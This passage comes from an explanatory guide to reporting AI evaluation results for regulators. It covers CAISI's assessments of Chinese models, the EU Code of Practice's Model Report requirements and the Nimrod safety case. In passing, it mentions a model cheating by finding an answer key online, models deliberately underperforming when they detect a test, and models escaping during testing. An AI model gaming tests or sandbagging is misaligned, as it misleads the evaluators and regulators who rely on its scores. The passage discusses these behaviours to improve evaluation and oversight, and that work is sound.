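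At 40 hours a week, a person would need about a day and a half for the shortest of these tasks and nearly seven weeks for the longest. Neither extreme is simply wrong, but counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Reporting only one of the figures with a confidence interval would badly mislead an official, because the choice of rule affects the result far more than chance does.

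The International Network advises evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model they compare. This keeps the comparison fair in one respect, but evaluators still have to choose a scoring rule, and if one model cheats more than another, that choice may change which one ranks higher. When another reasonable rule would change the conclusion, the evaluator should report the results under both rules.

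### Accuracy and reliability

The Princeton researchers welcome the structure of CAISI's draft but think it focuses too much on accuracy. Their comment draws on more than 500 benchmark runs across 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with some independence) may succeed at a task 70% of the time and still be unreliable on any single attempt. It may also handle a technical fault well but fail when someone rewords the instructions.

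They divide reliability into four dimensions: whether a system behaves the same way each time, whether it still works when conditions change, whether it can detect when it is likely to fail, and how much damage its failures do. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but a combined measure of the first three dimensions improved only slightly. They ask NIST to recommend repeated runs, reworded prompts, and reporting both the worst and average outcomes. They also want authors to say whether a person will supervise the system, because 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant and far too low for a system that acts alone.

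The researchers are promoting their own framework, and they call their findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. Their protocol runs every task five times, which a small evaluator may not be able to afford. The central objection is still hard to dismiss, particularly for agents that can delete a database or spend money. It matters less for a test of dangerous knowledge, because a malicious user may need only one correct answer. NIST AI 800-3 also already provided part of what the researchers want, since its mixed models separate inconsistency on one question from differences between questions.

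NIST seems not to have replied publicly to the comments on its draft. It said at the draft's release that it didn't plan to publish them, so outsiders know mainly about those that commenters posted themselves. A coalition of civil rights groups praised the draft in its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) and hoped to see it strengthened and expanded. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked CAISI to acknowledge that people without technical training use the results, including for regulatory compliance and insurance. That request deserves an answer, because insurers usually can't correct for a badly worded score the way technical readers often can.

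### The summary sentence

Many officials will read only one sentence about a test. "Model B outperforms model A (87% against 83%)" is short and accurate about the 100 accounts, but readers will take it as a claim about the models in general, which the data don't support. Here is a better version:

> Model B found the fault in 87 of 100 accounts and model A in 83, but the test was too small to show which would do better on similar accounts (95% interval for the difference: −1.5 to 9.5 points).

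The counts show the size of the test, the phrase "similar accounts" limits the claim, and the interval is given for the comparison the reader cares about. If a scoring choice matters, it needs its own sentence, such as "Model B found the answer key online in three runs, which we counted as failures; counting them as successes would raise its score to 90." For the refusal test, the author could write, "The model refused all 300 requests, but it could still comply with up to about 1% of similar ones." A legislator can use these sentences without knowing what a standard error is.

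### A CAISI assessment: DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's reports show how hard this is for a whole model. According to NIST, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the centre to publish evaluations of the leading Chinese models. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, opens by claiming that the model's capabilities "lag behind the frontier by about 8 months". This is more informative for a policymaker than the opening of *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from half a year earlier, which says that the model trails the best US models but not by how much.

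CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
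| Mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Combined score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

The combined score comes from a calculation much like the simple mixed model above, with an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. A lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek V4 would solve a task half the time, Opus 4.6, which is about 200 points ahead, would solve it about three-quarters of the time.

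The estimate of "about 8 months" combines fields with very different results. DeepSeek V4 is level with the best US models in mathematics but more than 30 points behind GPT-5.5 in cyber tasks and abstract reasoning. CAISI gave the five fields equal weight, so among these nine benchmarks the single test of abstract reasoning counts as much as three mathematics contests together. Other weights could produce a different lag. The combined scores have confidence intervals, but the lag and the individual percentages do not. The table also omits GPT-5, the model that CAISI considers most similar to DeepSeek V4 and used to derive the eight-month figure.

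CAISI puts several important caveats in footnotes or an appendix. It estimated DeepSeek V4's cyber score from only a subset of the tasks. CAISI's SWE-Bench scores also tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and computing budgets. Its claim about cost is broader than its evidence. CAISI writes that DeepSeek V4 is more cost efficient than "other models of similar capability", but it compared prices with only one, GPT-5.4 mini, and only on tasks that both models solved. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% above.

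Calling those two models similar is defensible. GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 ± 46, so the difference is 51 points. If the errors are independent, the interval for that difference is about −3 to 105, which includes zero.

CAISI also did several things that other evaluators could copy. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It explained why it left two benchmarks out of the cost comparison. It also published a chart with DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks, on which the model looks equal to US rivals, beside benchmarks from CAISI's own suite, on which it looks weaker. The chart shows officials how much the choice of test matters. However, CAISI's caption describes its half of the chart as the benchmarks on which DeepSeek V4 "lags", and a suspicious reader could conclude that CAISI picked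 them for their results.

A more useful opening might have been: "On our tests, DeepSeek V4 performed about as well overall as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. It matched the best US models in mathematics but was far behind in cyber tasks and abstract reasoning."

A chart can lead readers to a conclusion that the text doesn't state. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that CAISI had found a widening gap, and objected that an independent index showed a roughly constant one. CAISI wrote only that the US lead tends to be about eight months. Its chart has a trend line for each country, and CAISI could have added a sentence beneath it saying whether it believed the gap had changed.

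### Kimi K3 and the unnamed rivals

In July, CAISI and UK AISI assessed the hacking abilities of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. The chart in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) has a good caption, explaining that higher means more capable and that the bars are 95% confidence intervals. But the comparison is with an average for leading US models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that the assessment did not name these models, so nobody outside the institutes can repeat the comparison.

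Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a benchmark of 41 software vulnerabilities, and the US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institutes had switched off the US models' safeguards, so 76.2% measures what those models can do, not what an ordinary customer can get from them. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, but by the calculation for clean results, it might still do so for up to about 7% of similar vulnerabilities. It also completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true rate from 2% to 40%.

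The institutes' main conclusion was that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access to the network. A case officer can see from these conditions which companies should worry, and that the test provides little evidence about well-defended ones.

The Decoder misread the scale on another of the charts. It explained a rise of 400 points as a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task, but it is the odds that rise tenfold. If a model already solves half of its tasks, a tenfold jump in probability would take it above 100%. A note beside the axis, such as "400 points: from 50% to 91% of tasks solved", would have prevented the mistake.

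## The EU Model Report: evidence a regulator can demand

CAISI chooses what to tell readers about the models it tests. A company that files a Safety and Security Model Report with the EU AI Office has much less choice, because the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists what the report has to contain. The European Commission appointed Samwald, Bengio and colleagues as independent experts to draft the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which was published in July 2025. The chapter has ten commitments for companies whose models fall under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk, and Commitment 7 covers the Model Report.

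The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that companies can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this a "presumption of conformity". That is too strong, because under the Code's first objective, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office can still find a company non-compliant even if it has filed every report. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta said in 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Companies that don't sign must satisfy the Act by other means, and CSET expects the Code to indicate how much detail the AI Office will want from them too.

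Each signatory also writes a Framework, which explains how it assesses risks and decides whether to accept them across all its models. The Model Report applies the Framework to one model, or to several that can be understood only together.

| Measure | What the company supplies | Nearest equivalent in a research paper |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | The model, its versions, its uses and its intended behaviour | Methods |
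| 7.2 | Reasons for going ahead, and what would undermine them | None |
| 7.3 | Risk analysis, test results, safeguards and plans for the next six months | Methods and results |
| 7.4 | Reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers | Peer reviews, which readers seldom see |
| 7.5 | Technical advances that change the risks | Discussion |
| 7.6 | Updates with a changelog | Corrections |
| 7.7 | Delivery to the AI Office, almost without redactions | Publication |

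Under Measure 7.1, the company describes the model's architecture and training and says whether it uses the model to develop, oversee or test other models. It also supplies the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a user writes anything) and lists the topics on which the model should refuse to help. An officer can later compare this intended behaviour with what the model did in the tests.

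### Justifying a release

Measure 7.2 requires the company to defend its decision to go ahead with the model, whereas a research paper can stop after reporting a score and discussing its limits. The company must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it made the decision. The result resembles a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

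The standard for "acceptable" comes from the company's own Framework. For each of the main risks, the company defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. CSET argues that defining them in advance stops companies from adjusting their tolerance shortly before a release. This is only partly true, because a company may revise its Framework, though it must record how and why it did so and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it.

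The company must also leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the test, the test understated its ability, or users get around the safeguards. The Code gives no formula for this margin. As an example, suppose a company requires strict safeguards for any model that finds the fault in 75 or more of the 100 accounts of failed experiments from the earlier sections. Its model finds 62 with the safeguards off. The 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 71%, so only four points remain for better testing methods and later improvements. The testers' own search tool and repeated attempts had already raised the score by 17 points.

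The company would be wise to treat the model as if it had crossed the line. Its justification might read:

> With its safeguards off, the model found the fault in 62 of 100 accounts (95% interval 52% to 71%). That is below our threshold of 75, but a better search tool could close the gap, so we applied the safeguards we require for models above the threshold. With the safeguards on, the model found the fault in 4, so we consider the risk acceptable. Our reasoning would fail if users could reliably get around the safeguards or if anyone stole the model. Our chief risk officer approved the release after reading the outside evaluator's report.

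The sentence about when the reasoning would fail may be the most useful one for a case officer, and most papers have no equivalent. It names events that the officer can watch for, and the company must update the Model Report if one of them happens. A condition like "if new information emerges" is too vague because it is always met.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that companies decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The criticism underrates the Code, which requires signatories to justify their tiers and keep a record of their key decisions for the AI Office. But the paper is right about stopping, which no item in Commitment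 7 covers. One sentence in the report would be enough: "We stopped after four weeks because the last two methods we tried raised the score by less than a point."

### Results with and without safeguards

Under Measure 7.3 of Commitment 7, the company reports all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. It also explains how it ran and scored the tests, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human baselines. STREAM covers most of this, but a Model Report must also cover cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

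The company must also compare the risk from the model as released, safeguards included, with the risk from the fully elicited model. In the example, that means reporting the 4 beside the 62. With both numbers, a reader can see that the model knows a lot of biology and that public safety depends on the safeguards. A reader who sees only the 4 may think the model knows little biology.

This comparison also determines how much more testing the company must do. Under Appendix 3 of the Code, the more the case for release relies on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the company must test it, including against people trying to break it. If the fully elicited model scored 10, the company could justify a light check, but if it scored 62, an officer should expect a full account of the attempts to break the safeguards.

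The company also estimates the probability and severity of each harm, and may use either numbers or words. The Code's examples include "moderate" and "probability: unlikely", but it defines neither term. The experiments on climate reports suggest that readers will interpret such words differently, so a company should add a range or say that it has no basis for one.

### Five random samples

For each relevant evaluation, the company supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs so that the AI Office can interpret the results independently. A sample may be a single answer or, for agents, a trajectory, which is a record of everything the agent did during a task. The company must also include any trajectory that strongly affects its view of a risk, and the office can ask for a larger random sample.

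Research papers often print a few examples too, but these are usually handpicked. Random selection makes it harder to show only flattering examples, and it can reveal mistakes that don't show up in an average. An officer might find that the grader counted a refusal as ignorance, that a tool crashed halfway through, or that the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested.

Five samples will usually expose only common faults. If a share f of the records contains a fault, the chance that n random records include at least one of them is

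1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Share of records with the fault | Chance that five samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

In five samples, a grader that fails half the time will almost certainly show up, but one that fails on a tenth of answers will probably go unnoticed. Five clean samples are weak evidence that a test ran properly, so an officer who doubts an important evaluation should ask for about 30. A single bad sample is also a good reason to ask for more.

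The samples also have to be random, but an officer can't tell whether they are by looking at them, and the Code sets no method for drawing them. A company could address this by numbering all its records and letting the officer choose the numbers. It should also explain what each sample shows, since few lawyers at the office will be able to interpret 40 pages of computer commands without help.

### What Appendix 3 asks of a test

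Under the Code, companies commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The Code's definition of internal validity is broader than the one in the first section and covers almost anything that could make a result inaccurate within the test itself. Its examples include samples that are too small, test questions that leaked into the training data, and human graders who knew which model they were grading. Companies may also need to check whether the model can evade oversight, for example by deliberately performing badly when it detects a test.

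A company can show external validity by describing the test environment, how it differs from the real world, and how varied it is. For the 100 accounts, it might write that every task was on paper, that each took under an hour, and that real misuse would require weeks of practical work. The officer can then judge how far to trust the test.

Results are reproducible if other people can get consistent results with the same data and code under the same conditions. Scientists normally publish these materials, but the company can instead release them securely to the AI Office. This keeps dangerous content private, though the office may then be the only body able to repeat the work. Independent reproduction and peer review also count as evidence of reproducibility.

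The Code commits companies to the three qualities but gives only examples of how to show them. For instance, a company need not measure statistical significance if it can demonstrate internal validity another way. That flexibility is sensible for methods that change every few months. It also means an officer can't reject an evaluation just because one familiar item is missing.

Appendix 3 is more specific about testing effort. Testers must be as skilled as the people who might misuse the model, and their tools must match those that ordinary users will probably have. They also need access to the version with the fewest safeguards and enough time to test it. The appendix describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, so a company that allowed only five would need to explain why.

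### Delivering and updating the report

A signatory gives the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. It may redact only what national security laws require. It may not remove commercial secrets, because EU law obliges the office to protect them. A writer used to system cards therefore has to include what those public documents leave out.

The deadline doesn't give the office time to approve a model before release. A company could comply by delivering hundreds of pages on launch day. A company that the office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it submits an interim report without delay.

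The interim report contains the reasons for proceeding (7.2) and the material changes to the risk landscape (7.5), but does not have to include the test results. For three weeks, an officer may have the argument for releasing a model but not most of the evidence, while people are already using the model. A careful company would put the decisive figures in the justification, as the example above does.

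The changes to the risk landscape are technical developments that could also affect other models. Samwald and colleagues give the example of a model whose written reasoning has become harder to read, which would weaken any safeguard that relies on reading it. A cheaper way to train powerful models across many sites would also count, because more groups could then build them. Companies may regard such facts as their most valuable secrets, and few would put them in a system card.

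A company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe its justification no longer holds. If it plans to release a change to the model that would undermine the justification, it must first complete a new risk assessment and update the report. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when a stronger model will replace the old one within a month. Each update has a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why. An entry such as "We raised our estimate of cyber risk because an outside team solved 9 of 20 tasks that our own testers had failed" would let the officer go straight to the relevant page, while "Revised section 4" would not be enough.

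These duties begin when a company puts a model on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. The Code expects companies to assess risks throughout development, but a model tested only in-house may have no Model Report for an officer to consult.

### How an outside finding gets in

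Independent researchers can't file a Model Report, but the most direct way to get a finding into one is to work as an independent external evaluator before release. Companies must involve such evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or an early search finds nobody qualified. Evaluators must be financially independent of the company and free to reach their own conclusions. Under Measure 7.4, the company includes or links to any available report from them in its Model Report, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. If the company involved no external evaluators, it explains why.

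After release, a company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It publishes the criteria for choosing them. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. A researcher who wants to test a model should therefore look for the published selection criteria before negotiating access privately.

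Researchers without special access can still give a company grounds for an update. The Code lists developments that undermine the external validity of earlier tests, improve the state of the art in testing, or otherwise suggest that the risk assessment was materially wrong. A short letter can make the connection for the company:

> Your June system card reports that the model found the fault in 62 of 100 accounts. When we gave it a freely available search tool and ten attempts per account, it found the fault in 81 of the same 100 accounts, which is above the threshold of 75 in your published Framework. We attach our code, all our transcripts and a list of the differences between our method and yours.

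The letter is about the company's own argument, so it is hard for the company to dismiss as general research. The company still decides whether the grounds are reasonable, and it only has to finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time". Sending a copy to the AI Office may help, because the office can then ask what the company did in response.

The scientific panel's alerts are a third way for findings to reach the regulator. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel's experts took up their posts in June 2026 in a personal capacity. In November they discussed their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The panel has contributed questions to the office's latest requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. A researcher could reasonably send a finding to a panel member who works on the subject,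 with one page on why the risk could spread widely in the EU. The member may decide that the finding doesn't merit an alert, and no alert seems to have become public so far.

Companies that build products on someone else's model have a stronger position because they have a legal right to complain to the office about the model's developer. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, a well-supported complaint can supply the facts for an inquiry. A researcher whose finding affects one of these products may therefore get further by working with the company that makes it.

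### Enforcement since August 2026

The Mondaq article dates the AI Office's first information requests to 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported them by the 26th, which supports Mätzler's date of 24 August. One set concerned safety and security, including protection against human and AI-related threats, independent external evaluations, and how companies monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients. The office also asked more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with it for those summaries and for details of how they comply with copyright law.

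Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". The word "simple" does not necessarily mean that a company can decline to answer. For certain AI systems that the office supervises, a simple request creates no obligation to answer, although a misleading answer can still lead to a fine. But requests to developers of general-purpose models rest on Article 91 of the Act, and the Mondaq article describes them as legally binding. Each of these requests must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline and the information required, and must warn of possible fines.

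Developers of general-purpose models risk a fine if they ignore a request or give an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The €15 million maximum therefore applies only to developers with turnover below €500 million.

A company that omits a failed test from an answer to the AI Office may have given an incomplete reply, whereas a scientist who omits one may face criticism from colleagues. Companies therefore need to distinguish between "we tested this and found nothing", "we did not test this" and "we do not yet know", and when they do not yet know, they should say when they will provide the missing information. They should also check every answer against the Model Report, since an officer is likely to read the two side by side.

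If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. In May 2026, by contrast, EU regulators depended on what companies offered them. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings about it.

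It is less certain whether the office can use the new power well. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the news site Heise, reported that by September the Commission was building its own secure test environments. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. No completed evaluation under Article 92 seems to be public.

Even less is known about how officers review Model Reports, because the reports are mostly not public. Companies only have to publish a summary, from which they may remove sensitive commercial information, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET regrets this limit because it reduces outside scrutiny. The summaries that California's SB 53 requires companies to publish give the public more to read, though less than the AI Office receives.

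Outsiders can therefore judge the use of Model Reports only indirectly. The August questions about outside evaluations, security and monitoring overlap with what a Model Report should contain. The office may have asked them because the reports contained little about these subjects, because it wanted to check the reports, or because some recipients had never filed one, but public information doesn't show which.

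*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026), published just before enforcement began, reports OpenAI's description of how its practices match the Code, but that description doesn't show what evidence the office received. In October, Virkkunen said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. A company that gives dramatic warnings in interviews and a calm justification in its Model Report should expect a question about the difference.

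The European Commission's guidance, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), interprets Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, and includes a detailed checklist. A similar checklist for Commitment 7 would help writers more than general advice, but none seems to exist.

### Is it better to prescribe the contents?

The main argument for prescribing the report's contents is that companies otherwise leave out different things, as the three system cards from spring 2025 did. In assessments from the same period that CSET cites, companies almost never defined an acceptable level of risk, and fewer than half reported substantive tests for large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. The Code requires signatories to supply both. When every report has the same parts, officers can also compare companies' reports more easily and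 see at once if a part is missing.

The Commission claims that companies that sign will have a lighter administrative burden than if they proved compliance in other ways. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible, because a company with no list to follow would have to guess what the office wants and then answer questions about whatever it missed.

The burden is still considerable. Measure 7.3 alone has 18 lettered items, several with parts of their own, and a company may have to go through them again every six months. Samwald and colleagues ease this somewhat by letting smaller companies give less detail and letting all companies refer to documents the office already has. Nobody needs to repeat an assessment that is still appropriate, and the level of detail should be proportionate to the risk.

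The office also has to read these reports. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafting chairs say they expected the rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. If 15 companies each had two leading models and updated each model's report twice a year, the office would receive 60 reports a year. The chairs warned that the Act's threshold for computing power could soon cover hundreds of models unless the Commission changed it. They wanted 100 staff for the AI safety unit alone. Without enough people to read them, longer reports will mainly delay the office's reviews.

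The other danger is boilerplate, because the Code relies heavily on words such as "appropriate" and "state of the art" that a company can easily copy into its answers. "We used state-of-the-art elicitation appropriate to the risk" repeats the commitment and gives the officer no information. "Two engineers spent 300 hours on prompts and tools, which raised the score from 45 to 62" takes about as long to read and can be checked against the company's records. Nobody seems to have measured how common such boilerplate is, and only the AI Office could, because the reports are confidential.

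Some parts of the Model Report are harder to fill with boilerplate than others. A company can't prepare random samples before it runs the test, and if it states a specific condition for failure, it can be held to it. Descriptions of procedures are much easier to reuse, particularly in a six-monthly update, where most of the text may be unchanged. An officer with little time should probably start with the changelog, then read the justification and the samples, and turn to the procedures only if one of those raises a question.

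## The Nimrod safety case: when a long report fails its readers

A Model Report's "reasons for proceeding" resemble a safety case. AI developers have begun to borrow this form, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to safety-critical industries. In Britain's nuclear industry, the organisation that runs a site writes and owns the safety case, and inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assess it, according to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026). The Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft also had a safety case, but it missed the fault that most probably killed 14 people.

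### The parts of a safety case

A claim is a statement the writer wants the reader to accept. Evidence is the test results, records and expert judgements that support it. The argument is the writer's explanation of why this evidence is enough, and the assumptions are whatever the writer takes for granted in that explanation. A large claim usually rests on smaller ones, so the whole case is shaped like a tree.

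Here is a small tree for an invented AI model:

- Main claim: With its safeguards on, the model gives people without biology training no meaningful help in planning work with dangerous pathogens. "Meaningful" means raising their success rate by at least 10 percentage points over internet search.
- Argument: Such a person could get help by asking the model, by getting around its safeguards, or by obtaining a copy without safeguards. None of these would work.
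  - Claim 1: Asking the model gives no meaningful help.
    - Evidence: In a randomised trial with 800 people, 41% succeeded with the model and 40% with internet search (95% interval for the difference: −6 to 8 points).
    - This could fail if people learn to use the model better over several weeks than they did in one afternoon.
  - Claim 2: Novices cannot get around the safeguards.
    - Evidence: Outside testers tried for 300 hours and found no method that a novice could follow.
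    - This could fail if the testers missed a method, or if somebody publishes one after release.
  - Claim 3: Novices cannot obtain a copy without safeguards.
    - Evidence: A security review found no way for outsiders to copy the model.
    - This could fail if the reviewers did not consider employees or partner companies.
- Assumption: Planning is the step where novices most need help. This could fail if the model is more useful for finding out why an experiment went wrong.

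The conclusion depends on the definition of "meaningful" as much as on the trial. The interval ends at 8 points, below the limit of 10, so the trial supports claim 1. If the company had set the limit at 5 points, the same trial would not have ruled out meaningful help. With the same success rates, the company would have needed nearly 1,200 people in each group, instead of 400, to rule it out.

The main claim could also be false even if all the evidence is sound. For example, a novice might be able to split the task into harmless-looking questions and put them to several companies' models. No test in the tree covers this fourth route, so a reviewer should probably examine the argument before checking the numbers.

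A summary can easily lose the words "with its safeguards on". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that assert safety directly from claims that hold only under certain constraints. A press officer who shortens the main claim to "the model gives novices no meaningful help" has turned a constrained claim into a direct one, for which the tree has no evidence.

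### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, the Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

Haddon-Cave concludes that fuel most likely overflowed while the Nimrod was refuelling in the air, and ignited on a duct that carried hot air through the same bay. He traces the danger to design flaws from about 1969, 1979 and 1989. These findings are in the executive summary of his report, which a project management training company has reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

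The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. The Nimrod's took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave believed that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

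### Hazards left open

A safety case for an aircraft already in service lists everything that could cause an accident. Each entry is closed once the seriousness of the hazard and the controls on it have been assessed. BAE Systems left 40% of the Nimrod's hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with some hazards in both groups. One of these was Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire involving the hot-air duct.

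At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards remained. The ministry's team failed to read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable", on what Haddon-Cave considered a plainly inadequate basis. In the terms of the tree above, H73 was still a claim without evidence, even with the new rating.

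A few sentences at the top of the first page would have made this hard to miss:

> We have left 40% of the hazards open and have not classified 30%. They include H73, a possible catastrophic fire if fuel reaches a hot-air duct. Please do not accept this safety case until we have assessed them.

BAE Systems evidently didn't want to say plainly how many hazards were still open, so advice on clear writing would not have helped. The Ministry of Defence could have required a count of open hazards on the first page of every safety case and sent back any report without one. An AI regulator could require the same count, so that a case officer could see at once how many identified risks the developer had not yet assessed.

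### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. They did have some evidence for their assumption, since a long record without a catastrophe is some indication of safety.

The 30-year record was weaker evidence than it looked, though. BAE Systems' predecessor had fitted the permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment only in about 1989, and the air force had used the aircraft much more heavily since the late 1990s. Much of the record therefore came from aircraft that were newer, had different equipment and were used less heavily. A developer makes a similar mistake if it cites an earlier AI model's clean record as evidence that a more capable new model is safe.

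In November 2004, four months before the ministry's team finished the safety case, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

An earlier report, by a 1998 review team from the air force's flight safety inspectorate, warned of low staffing, declining experience and a growing conflict between shrinking resources and steady or rising demands. According to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's review, these concerns were dismissed in meeting notes as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". Ten years later, junior staff told Haddon-Cave much the same.

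Anyone who writes up bad news can expect this response. Attaching a number or a dated incident to each warning helps, because a reader who wants to dismiss it then has to dispute a fact. Even that may not have been enough in 1998, when the ministry was about to start years of cuts. Its logistics organisation soon had to reduce costs by 20% in five years. Haddon-Cave concluded that this pressure distracted the project team from the safety case, although he did not excuse the individuals.

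### Length and distance from users

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) repeats the twelve shortcomings his review found in military safety cases in general. The first is bureaucratic length. Many cases were repetitive and full of impenetrable detail, often to justify an invoice or give the report a "thud factor". They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Outside consultants wrote many of them, sometimes without ever seeing the aircraft, and the documents then sat on shelves.

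None of the aircrew or engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrod fleet was based, had helped to write the aircraft's safety case, and very few knew that it existed. They therefore couldn't correct it or use it to learn which hazards to watch for. At an AI company, the closest equivalents are probably the staff who handle reports of misuse. They are likely to be the first to notice that people are getting around a safeguard, but they can only raise the alarm if they know that the case for release depends on that safeguard.

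Length was not the main cause of the accident. A ten-page safety case that left out the open hazards would have been just as dangerous, and probably more convincing. Length may have made it easier for people to sign the case without reading it, but the manufacturer also concealed how much was unfinished, and those who signed strongly believed that nothing was wrong. Outsourcing also explains only part of the failure. In the speech, Haddon-Cave describes the case as "entirely outsourced" to the manufacturer, but according to his own review, the ministry's team rated H73 tolerable.

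*Safety Case Development* explains that the volume of evidence for a large system can obscure the main argument, and that a linear document makes it hard to show how the parts relate. Safety engineers therefore often draw the argument as a tree, in a standard form called goal structuring notation. Haddon-Cave had seen diagrams of this kind that were yards long, and he warned that complexity gives false comfort. He also passed on a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, that the number of boxes in a diagram is no measure of the argument's quality. A diagram of the main claim and the few claims directly below it is probably useful, as long as every box cites a page where the reader can check it.

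### What Haddon-Cave recommended

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", to remind people that their purpose is to manage risk. Each type of aircraft would have one case for its whole life, backed by a single register of risks. He wanted it to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

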